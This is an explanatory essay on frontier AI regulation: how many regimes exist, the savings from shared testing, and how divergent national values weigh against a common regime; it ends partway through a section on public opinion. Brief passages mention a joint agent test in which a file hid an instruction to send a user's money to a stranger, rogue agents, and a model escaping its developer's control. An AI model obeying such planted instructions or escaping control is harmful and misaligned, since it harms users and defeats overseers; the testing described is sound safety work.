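# How many regulatory regimes should govern frontier AI, and would states join a common one voluntarily?

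## What a regulatory regime is, and how many govern frontier AI today

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems people build on them. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract or work through a long computer task by itself. Only a few companies make such models. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the firms known as "frontier labs", and China has several of its own. These companies can sell the same model in dozens of countries, and a failure in one country can do damage in another, so many governments have reason to regulate the same product. They can do so separately, in groups, or all under one set of rules. Sharing rules spreads the cost of oversight and takes account of harm that crosses borders, but it also subjects countries with different values to the same rules.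 Economists have long studied this trade-off in local government, political unions and pollution treaties.

A regulatory regime is a set of binding or voluntary rules, together with the body that sets, checks or enforces them for a defined group of developers or territories. The body matters as much as the rules. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the British AI minister (Narayan, 2026) recalled that the laws Parliament passed before 1833 to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The state then created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

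A common regime is a regulatory regime that several states share, and accession is a state's decision to join one and accept its obligations. The European Union's AI Act is the obvious common regime for AI, since it binds 27 countries. It is a slightly unusual case of accession because no member state decided separately to join it. The act binds them because they had already joined the Union, mostly decades earlier and for other reasons.

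### The jobs that make up regulation

"Regulation" is used loosely for at least five jobs. The first is setting standards, which means deciding what a developer must do or how safe a model has to be. The second is testing models, for instance by trying to get one to help with a cyberattack. The third, which exists only in some fields, is licensing or approval, where a company needs permission before it sells a product, as with medicines. The fourth is receiving incident reports. The fifth is enforcing the rules with fines, orders or exclusion from the market.

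One agency can do all of this, but it doesn't have to. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with over a hundred technical experts by Narayan's count, tests frontier models but cannot fine anyone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, but the institute had resumed testing by October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models. So a country can specialise in testing, but a tester without legal powers seems to depend on the goodwill of the developer and the developer's home government.

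### One developer in Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing

Imagine a developer in San Francisco that sells one model in Brussels, in Sacramento (the capital of California) and in Beijing. Its lawyers would draw up something like this:

| Function | Brussels | Sacramento | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | The AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply | The developer writes and publishes its own safety framework | National measures on generative AI, including rules on content |
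| Testing | The developer tests; the Commission may evaluate the model itself | The developer tests and publishes a summary | The developer carries out a security assessment |
| Approval | None before sale | None before sale | Filing with the internet regulator for services that can sway public opinion |
| Incident reports | To the EU's AI Office | To the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | To the authorities, when the service produces unlawful content |
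| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and fines under other laws |

Three columns suggest three regimes. That count is defensible, but it goes wrong in several ways.

One difficulty is that a law passed in one jurisdiction can have global effects. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. If a developer adds a safeguard during training to comply, customers in Brazil probably get it too, because training a second model just for Europe would be expensive. The safety framework that California requires also has effects beyond the state, since anyone in the world can read it. By contrast, a developer can meet Chinese content rules with a filter on its Chinese service alone, which wouldn't affect users elsewhere. So a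 rule's reach depends a good deal on whether it applies when the developer builds the model or when somebody uses it.

Federations and unions make regimes even harder to count. In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model answers to the Commission for the model itself, but if a customer turns it into a tool for screening job applicants, national authorities oversee that use. Germany has given the central role to its Federal Network Agency and a separate one to the financial supervisor BaFin, as Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes. Italy has added criminal penalties for companies that fail to adopt required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk systems, in force since 30 September 2026 according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. The same EU law therefore has many enforcers, and the penalties differ by country. In the United States, the Computer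 & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That count includes AI laws of every sort, and only a handful of state laws put duties on the developers of the largest models.

Finally, two regimes can share tests without sharing penalties. The developer can test once whether its model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and use the results in both the EU and California. If it then hides a bad result and its turnover is €10 billion, the maximum penalty is €300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. Whether the developer faces one regime or two depends on which row of the table one considers, so it is probably best to count regimes separately for each function.

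### The rules in December 2026

The EU has the most developed regime. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission can now also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office, the Commission's unit for this work, sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for models that the AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, found supervision very cooperative until August and thinks the office now expects companies to have their documents ready (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).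 The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

It is less clear how much of this the EU can carry out. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the model-evaluation unit's staff at 36, perhaps a third of the staff Britain has for testing, who have no enforcement role.

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office will share enforcement. The ban can also cover general-purpose image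 tools. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider is in breach if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the tool's design and the safeguards do not reliably prevent it.

The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but states have passed their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. States also regulate how AI is used. Illinois, for example, has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate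 against protected groups. More state laws may follow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia will reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in the year, which covers safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers.

The federal government could override these laws, a step called pre-emption. For a year it has tried to do so without a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, asked for comments on a theory under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws. The Electronic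 Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws, and no court has settled the question. Pressure may still lead states to change their laws without a ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter law in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought.

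The FRONTIER Act is the bill to watch. It grew out of a bipartisan draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered in June. Its July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November, and on 19 November the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead override only weaker state laws and let stricter ones survive, an arrangement known as floor pre-emption. This change matters a lot for the number of regimes. The July text would leave the San Francisco developer with one American rulebook in those areas. Under a floor, the developer would still have to follow California's act wherever it is stricter, and somebody would have to decide which law is stricter.

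Neither version looks close to passing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes, and gives the Democrats 56 seats in the next Senate. That is short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and well short of the number needed to override a veto. There is some agreement on how to divide oversight between Washington and the states. The National Governors Association, which speaks for governors of both parties, wants Washington to oversee risks of national and international scope and the states to keep control over how people use AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Under that plan, the United States would have roughly one regime for frontier developers and fifty for everyone else.

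The federal government's existing arrangements are voluntary. The first was an executive order of June 2026, which Fortune describes as a voluntary collaboration with American developers. At the end of September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord as internal controls, audits and board oversight. In a White House statement of 3 December, carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their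 compliance by 31 January.

The Accord counts as a regulatory regime under the definition above, though a minimal one. It has rules, a fixed group of developers and an auditor. But the companies hire the auditor, the review goes to their own boards, and no public body can penalise a company that falls short. No other state has joined, so it is not a common regime. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force, which would change this assessment considerably.

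China has regulated generative AI since August 2023, when measures from the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, took effect. They cover services for the public in mainland China, but not models that a company only develops or uses in-house. Content must conform to "core socialist values", and a service that can sway public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. Of the requirements in the table above, this is in practice the closest to a licence. The measures largely regulate the content that reaches the public, whereas the Californian act covers catastrophic harm.

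The United Kingdom still has no frontier AI law, although it is moving closer to one. In October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it investigate security incidents involving AI, with details to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

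Commentators disagree about how far that clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, who runs a business that monitors AI agents, complains in *Cyber security* that it is too narrow, because the government could gather information after somebody loses control of an agent but reporting near misses would stay voluntary. Asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to reply in writing. If Smith is right, Britain is about to acquire a regime with global reach through a cyber-security law. But at the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming, and much will depend on the secondary legislation.

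At least four regimes have binding rules that already apply to developers of frontier AI: the EU's, California's, China's and South Korea's. South Korea's AI Basic Act has set safety requirements for the largest models since January 2026. New York's rules will add another regime in January 2027. The count is closer to one if it includes only regimes that can approve a model before release. It rises by one if voluntary rules count, because it then includes the Accord. International declarations and talks exist alongside these regimes.

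### The best number and the number that lasts

We can't tell from this whether there are too many regimes or too few. That question combines two that are easily confused: which number would be best for everybody, and which number would come about and last if every state could do as it liked.

Suppose ten households share a private lane in a snowy place. One plough can clear the whole lane for little more than it costs to clear half, which favours a single contract. But some households leave for work at five in the morning, and others have dogs and don't want salt on the ground, so a single contract always gives somebody the wrong hour or the wrong grit. The efficient number of contracts, perhaps two, is the one that gives all ten households the greatest total net benefit, counting any household that has no contract.

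The stable number of contracts is the one that persists when each household may join, leave or merge its contract with another. Suppose the lane starts with two contracts, the efficient number. The family in the middle notices that the plough has to pass its gate anyway, so it cancels and keeps using the cleared lane while its neighbours pay. The neighbours' bills rise, another family drops out, and after a few winters there is one small contract and a stretch of lane that nobody clears. Each family made a sensible choice for itself, but the ten together are worse off than when they started.

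For countries and safety oversight, as for households and snow clearing, the efficient number of regimes is the one that gives the highest total welfare across all countries, members or not. The stable number is the one that survives when states may join, leave or merge as they choose. The two numbers may be the same, but there is no general reason they should be. A lane can also have more than one stable arrangement. If all ten households already share a contract and leaving means buying a plough, they may all stay even though two contracts would suit them better. If each household already owns a plough, they may never start sharing.

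## What is saved when countries share safety oversight

Countries can save money by sharing AI oversight because some of its costs are about the same however many countries it covers. For example, writing a test of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon takes about as much work for one country as for thirty. Other costs rise with the number of models, because an overseer has to rerun its tests whenever a developer releases a new one. Still others rise with the number of countries, because each has its own languages, courts and local companies.

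If thirty countries regulate separately and thoroughly, they write thirty sets of tests and run all thirty on every model. Under one overseer, they write one set and run it once per model. They save much less on the costs of work that must be done for each country, such as translating the tests into its language or taking companies to court there.

### How the savings arise

The most detailed public breakdown of these costs comes from IFP, a Washington think tank. It estimated that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, would need $84 million a year to do the work the Trump administration had assigned it. This includes $24.6 million for developing standards and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do) and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the evaluations. IFP wants CAISI to have a larger budget, so it has some reason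 to estimate high. But Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

Building the tests is the clearest case of a fixed cost. Specialists have to decide which abilities would count as dangerous, write tasks that measure them, and check that a high score reflects real ability outside the laboratory. IFP expects the tests to last many years before they need major updates, so most of the engineering would come at the start. That seems optimistic in such a fast-moving field. If tests become outdated after a year or two, every country that builds its own has to keep rebuilding them, which strengthens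 the case for sharing.

Running the tests also takes a lot of labour. Evaluators try different scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's working to see whether it really solved a problem or failed because the question was faulty. Institutes don't seem to publish the price of a single evaluation. If a centre on IFP's budget tested twenty models a year, the monitoring and testing line would come to just under $700,000 per model. Computing is extra, but by IFP's proportions it would be less than $6 million a year for the whole centre, so most of the money goes on people.

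Qualified staff are also the hardest resource to get. IFP puts the full cost of a technical post at about $350,000 a year, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that good evaluators could easily earn more in the private sector. Governments that open new institutes partly hire from one another. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that one early recruit to the EU's safety unit came from the British institute. If thirty institutes each want a virologist who understands language models, some may not find one.

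A large overseer can get access to unreleased models that a small one couldn't get however much it spent. The European Commission can back a request for access with a fine or a restriction on sales in 27 countries. Britain has no such power at present. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that it lacks both the EU's hold over a large market and America's direct influence over the industry. Its institute lost access for a time when the Trump administration shut out foreign testers. A country of five million people would have even less bargaining power. Developers also have reasons to prefer few testers, since each additional one takes up engineers' time and is another place from which an unreleased model could leak.

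Incident investigators have to be in place before anything happens, even though they have little to investigate in a quiet month. Britain's 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision), according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Few small countries could justify spending that much. Several countries may also want to investigate the same incident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Any other authority that opened an inquiry would put many of the same questions to the same engineers.

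### What governments spend now

Britain spends far more on testing than the United States. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced in October that the AI Security Institute will get £120 million on top of its annual budget. Its American counterpart, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The funding ratios probably differ because CAISI also had a $10 million loan spread over two years, which IFP estimates brings its funds to about $15 million.

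The American figure leaves out some related work. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) notes that the centre's $10 million was part of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the administration has also asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, in a year when NIST's total laboratory budget would fall from $844 million to $729 million.

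The EU's AI Office employed over 140 people in 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to a reply by the responsible commissioner quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Other counts put the safety unit at 36 or 37. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules on general-purpose models, about 40 more posts to come in 2027, and a panel of 60 outside experts. This may still be too few. The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff on general-purpose models by 2030.

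At IFP's price of $84 million a year each, 27 separate centres would cost the EU's members almost $2.3 billion a year, far more than one shared unit. That difference overstates what Europe would save by sharing, because countries as small as Malta would not spend $84 million a year on testing AI models. Most small countries would have no overseer without a shared one, so they mainly gain oversight rather than save money. The United States can easily afford its own centre. IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, so Washington has very little financial reason to share.

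### What happened when institutes tested together

An international network of government institutes has published three joint testing exercises. In the second, members tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in ten languages to see whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English and whether a second model can replace a human in marking the answers. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* lists 6,000 newly translated prompts, more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 longer cybersecurity tasks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the results as useful indications rather than the main point. In Malay and Cantonese, the model slipped into similar languages, which an English-speaking team might well have missed.

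The third exercise tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models simulated tools and set them tasks in nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, like a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human annotators checked their judgments. Britain led a separate strand that tested agents on cybersecurity.

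The joint testing saved work at several stages. Of the 158 tasks on fraud and leaked information, 148 came from collections that researchers had already published, although the team had to convert some from chatbot questions into jobs for an agent. Singapore then ran the tests for everyone, with France and South Korea running variations, and each institute supplied the languages it knew. Translation was harder than expected because the tools consisted of program code, and the translators had to agree on which parts of the code a Korean or French programmer would write in their own language.

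The exercises have provided only modest oversight so far. The third was meant to improve methods, and the published report describes the models only by size and whether their weights are open, so no regulator could use it against a particular developer. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, did not take part.

The division of labour also left some members dependent on others. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the documented role of every institute in all three exercises and found that those that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office ran some of the cybersecurity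 tests, though Adan and colleagues class it as running tests that others had designed. In their view, an evaluator is independent only if it can use its own judgement, run and repeat the tests, and count on being able to continue. Kenya's contribution doesn't show that it could run and repeat the tests alone. Sharing saves Kenya the expense of running the models, but if it doubts a result, it may have to rely on another institute to repeat the test.

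### What divergent rules cost developers

Developers also bear costs when rules differ. Fritz and Giardini, who run a database of digital regulation, compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph around 2024 and coded 70 requirements. Governments agreed on broad principles but carried them out differently. On fairness, for example, China and the EU both had rules against discrimination, but China also required content moderation and the EU required human oversight. The duplication is probably worst after an accident. A firm may owe separate notices under AI, cybersecurity and data-protection law in each market, with different deadlines and contents, when its engineers should be fixing the fault.

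Fritz and Giardini argue that these costs can be prohibitive and that small firms suffer most, but they don't quantify them. Good public estimates for frontier developers are hard to find, partly because the developers hold the spending data. Still, the reasoning is sound enough. Suppose compliance takes five specialists per regime, at IFP's figure of $350,000 each per year, and a company sells in four regimes. It would spend $7 million a year, which is 0.07% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion and 35% for one with revenue of $20 million.

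The claim that divergent rules favour large firms is plausible for AI in general but much weaker for frontier AI, where nearly every firm under the rules is already large. Legislators have mostly written frontier rules to exclude small companies, as California did with its computing threshold. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model does face divergent rules about how people use AI, but a common regime for frontier developers wouldn't remove those.

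The other evidence for high costs is that companies have delayed or withheld products. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a game in which a company can comply, evade the rules or leave the market, and they give Google's and Meta's departures from China as examples of leaving. Meta and Apple have also delayed or avoided launching AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Fritz and Giardini give another example of leaving, OpenAI's exit from China in 2024.

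These cases are weaker evidence than they seem that differences between countries' rules keep products off the market. The explanations come largely from the companies, which would gain from looser rules. The count of 131 American state AI laws has the same weakness, because a trade group produced it. Apple's difficulty in Europe was with competition law, by Fritz and Giardini's own account, so a common AI regime would not have solved it. A company may also hold back a product because a rule is strict, whether or not other countries have a different one. If the whole world had adopted the European rules, Meta might have delayed its launch everywhere. Some restrictions come from a single government and have nothing to do with divergence. In 2026, according to Transformer, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving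 it.

Lancieri and colleagues think that separate regimes can work well when compliance is cheap and economies of scale are small. Compliance is probably cheap for the largest developers as long as the regimes require similar documents and tests. It would not be if two regimes required different training, because a developer would then need two models.

### Copying the results instead

Governments can get much of their share of the saving without a common regime. If a British evaluator discovers that a model can break into banking software, an email is enough to tell the Canadians. UK AISI lists informing allied governments among its tasks, and the British and American bodies have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. Countries could go further and formally accept each other's tests, which is called mutual recognition.

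This arrangement is weak because whoever holds the results can stop sharing them. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Associated Press found that it was still not publishing. A country that had closed its own institute because the American reports were free would no longer have received them. Sharing the tests themselves has a different drawback. If the questions circulate widely, they can end up in developers' training data, and a good score then means very little.

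When countries share an overseer, a vacancy there affects all of them. The EU's safety unit, which covers 27 countries, had no permanent head from the middle of 2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays reporting by Politico. National bodies have vacancies too, as the American case shows, but Britain could continue testing while the United States looked for a director.

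Mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose an evaluator misses a dangerous ability one time in ten. Two independent evaluators will both miss it one time in a hundred. If thirty countries rely on one evaluator, the chance stays at one in ten, and all thirty are wrong when it misses. This is true whether they copy its results or belong to a common regime. Real institutes are less independent than this because they borrow from the same published tests, but a second team does seem to find more flaws. In the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. CAISI may have found some without being credited, but if it had been the only tester, some of the flaws the British institute found might have reached the public.

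A bad testing method can do more damage than a careless evaluator, because a common regime that adopted it would miss the same mistakes in every member country. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told Associated Press that earlier tests of agents checked only the outcome, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a serious mistake along the way. It is probably worth paying for two or three separate testing teams even inside one regime. On IFP's figures, a second team that built and ran its own tests would cost about $38 million a year before overheads, or a little over $1 million for each of thirty members.

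### The costs that do fall

A country that ran its own full centre on IFP's model would spend $84 million, including $38 million on building and running tests. It could save most of that $38 million through sharing tests and results alone, as long as their source stays reliable. A common regime makes access more secure because members have a right to the results.

Savings on access, investigation and paperwork depend more heavily on a common regime. Members can jointly demand access to a model and bar it from their combined market if the developer refuses. They can keep one team of investigators ready instead of thirty, and they stop bidding against each other for the same few specialists. The developer can file one incident report and one set of safety documents if members give up their own versions, which the EU's members have only partly done. The costs of translating tests, supervising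 local uses of AI and going to court stay roughly the same.

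## Divergent national values and the case for several regimes

A country has to weigh these savings against its preference cost, the loss it bears because the shared rule differs from the one it would have chosen. A country that wanted exactly the shared rule loses nothing, but one that wanted a very different rule can lose more than it saves.

### Oates's decentralisation theorem

The standard argument for letting places make their own rules comes from the economist Wallace Oates, who published his decentralisation theorem in 1972. He was writing about local and central government, and most later work on dividing powers between them follows him, according to *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities*. The theorem has four premises:

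1. What one place provides affects only the people who live there.
2. Any given level of provision costs the same whether the local or the central government supplies it.
3. Each local government chooses the level that is best for its own residents.
4. The central government supplies the same level everywhere.

If all four conditions hold, local provision does at least as well as any uniform level. Let B(s) be a country's net benefit from a rule of strictness s. B depends only on the country's own rule, because nothing spills over from the neighbours and a central body has no cost advantage. Each country has already picked the s that maximises its own B, so a uniform rule can't raise any country's B, or the total. The total stays the same only if the uniform rule also maximises every country's B.

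At least two of the theorem's premises are false for frontier AI, because a common regime saves money on tests and some harm crosses borders. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that every country should regulate AI by itself. It does imply that a common regime is better only if its savings, plus the harm it prevents abroad, exceed what countries lose by adopting rules that fit their preferences less well.

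Suppose two countries of equal size score safety rules from 0 (no duties) to 10 (no new model without a permit). One wants a 3, the other wants a 7, and they compromise on a 5. The first must then block some products it would rather allow, and the second must allow some it considers dangerous. Suppose also that each country loses $10 million a year times the square of its distance from the rule it wants. Economists often use a square because small departures from the ideal rule do little harm and large ones do a lot.

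Each country is two points from the compromise and loses $40 million, so the compromise costs them $80 million in total. On IFP's figures, building and running one set of tests instead of two would save them about $38 million a year, so they are better off with separate regimes. If they wanted a 4 and a 6, each would be one point from the compromise and lose $10 million, for a total of $20 million, and they would be better off sharing a regime. The savings equal the losses when the countries' preferences are about 2.8 points apart. The $10 million figure is arbitrary, and there don't seem to be good estimates of the real one, but small disagreements probably cost far less than large ones.

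A common rule tends to be harder on small countries. Suppose the country that wants a 7 has nine times as many people as the other, and losses grow with population. The rule with the lowest total loss is then 6.6, and the small country, with a tenth of the people, bears nine-tenths of that loss.

Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, in *International Unions* (2005), applied Oates's trade-off to countries that decide for themselves whether to join a union. The countries in their model differ only in how much they value a public good, and all members must adopt the same policy. The union that forms consists of countries with adjacent valuations. Countries whose valuations are far from the middle stay out because they would lose more by giving up their own policy than they would gain from coordination. On this reasoning, a common AI regime would consist of countries that already want similar rules.

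A central body may be able to treat different places differently. Besley and Coate let the central government provide different levels of public goods in different districts. If governments are benevolent, the usual disadvantages of centralisation then disappear, and the case for local control has to rest on how politicians actually behave. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* gives two reasons why central provision tends to be uniform anyway: a central agency can't easily find out what people want in each place, and voters press for equal treatment. Between states, part of the information problem is that a government can exaggerate its objections to get a better deal, and, as Alesina and colleagues point out, nobody can verify what it really prefers.

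Under a common AI regime, rules on how a model is used, such as Italy's criminal penalties, can vary by country more easily than rules on how it is trained.

### Values, beliefs and interests

Governments want different AI rules for different reasons, and not all of these would make them permanently unhappy with a common set of rules. One way to sort the reasons is to ask whether two governments would still want different rules if they had the same evidence and equally successful AI companies. If so, they disagree about values.

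Some disputes over frontier AI seem to reflect different national values. Governments disagree about whether a chatbot may mock the head of state, how much personal data a developer may train on, and whether the police may read a user's conversations without a court order. They can also disagree about acceptable risk. Two governments might agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, but one would still release it to speed up drug discovery while the other would not.

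The dispute over loss of control is mostly about facts. Suppose two governments would both ban any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping its developer's control. For the same model, one puts the chance at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 100,000. They disagree about whether to ban it, but they would agree if they had evidence that both trusted. Until then, a compromise doesn't necessarily make both worse off, because if the less worried government is wrong about the danger, a stricter rule than it wanted protects its own people.

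Factual disputes about the risks of frontier AI can last for decades. Governments may distrust each other's tests, and the most convincing evidence of loss of control could be an accident. A government that is sure of its own estimate will resist a common rule as firmly as if its values were at stake. But research can narrow factual disagreements in a way that it can't narrow differences in values, and a common regime could pay for that research.

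Other disputes come from competing interests, above all over who leads in AI. A government whose companies are ahead may oppose a strict rule that it would have welcomed if a rival were ahead. Much of what it stands to lose would be transferred to other countries. If a rule costs an American developer $1 billion in sales and a Chinese developer picks them up, total welfare across the two countries hardly changes. Since the efficient number of regimes depends on total welfare, such a loss isn't a good reason for having more regimes, although it may well stop the American government from joining a common one. Sales that nobody picks up do reduce total welfare, because someone goes without a useful product.

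Most real disputes involve both national values and commercial interests. Governments have some reason to disguise the commercial part, since protecting free expression sounds better than protecting domestic developers.

### A rule on political content and a rule on biological weapons

A common rule on what a model may write about politics would have to reconcile conflicting national laws. The US constitution would stop Congress from imposing anything like China's "core socialist values" rule, and Germany prohibits Holocaust denial, which is legal in the United States. More evidence wouldn't settle these differences. A compromise, such as a rule that protects serving leaders from criticism but allows open discussion of history, would offend Americans without satisfying the Chinese government.

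Sharing a regime would also save very little here. Each country would still need people who know its language and politics to judge a model's answers, and local filters already let developers follow different rules. What a chatbot tells a user in Beijing about Chinese history rarely harms anyone in Brazil. Oates's premises nearly hold, so separate rules are better. The main exception is a model that its developer has trained to avoid certain subjects and then released for anyone to download, because people who download it in other countries may get the restriction too.

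One possible rule would prohibit models that help amateurs make biological weapons. Probably no government wants its citizens to have such help. Governments may disagree about how much a model adds to what a library offers, but they can test that. The tests are expensive to write and much the same everywhere, and a disease can spread to countries that had no say in the rule.

Some disagreement about values would remain. A model that refuses every dangerous question also refuses some legitimate ones from vaccine researchers, so a country with a large drug industry may want a looser threshold. Governments may also want an unrestricted version for their own laboratories. In the two-country example, a one-point gap would cost $5 million a year, against $38 million saved on testing. Even if the true loss were several times larger, sharing would still save money overall.

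### How far public opinion differs between countries

Opinion polls offer some evidence of how large the gaps between countries are. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries, not including China, by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, plus two separate samples of Americans that spring. It asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, and how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively.

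*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a larger study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, did include China. It surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

| Survey | Share of adults who | Lowest | Median or average | Highest |
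|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues | Feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 16% (South Korea) | 34% | 50% (US, Italy) |
| Poushter and colleagues | Trust their own country to regulate AI | 22% (Greece) | 55% | 89% (India) |
| Poushter and colleagues | Trust the EU to regulate AI | 26% (Brazil) | 53% | 72% (Nigeria) |
| Poushter and colleagues | Trust the US to regulate AI | 21% (France) | 37% | 79% (Nigeria) |
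| Poushter and colleagues | Trust China to regulate AI | 7% (Japan) | 27% | 79% (Nigeria) |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Worry at least moderately about AI's risks | 67% (China) | 79% | 87% (Greece) |
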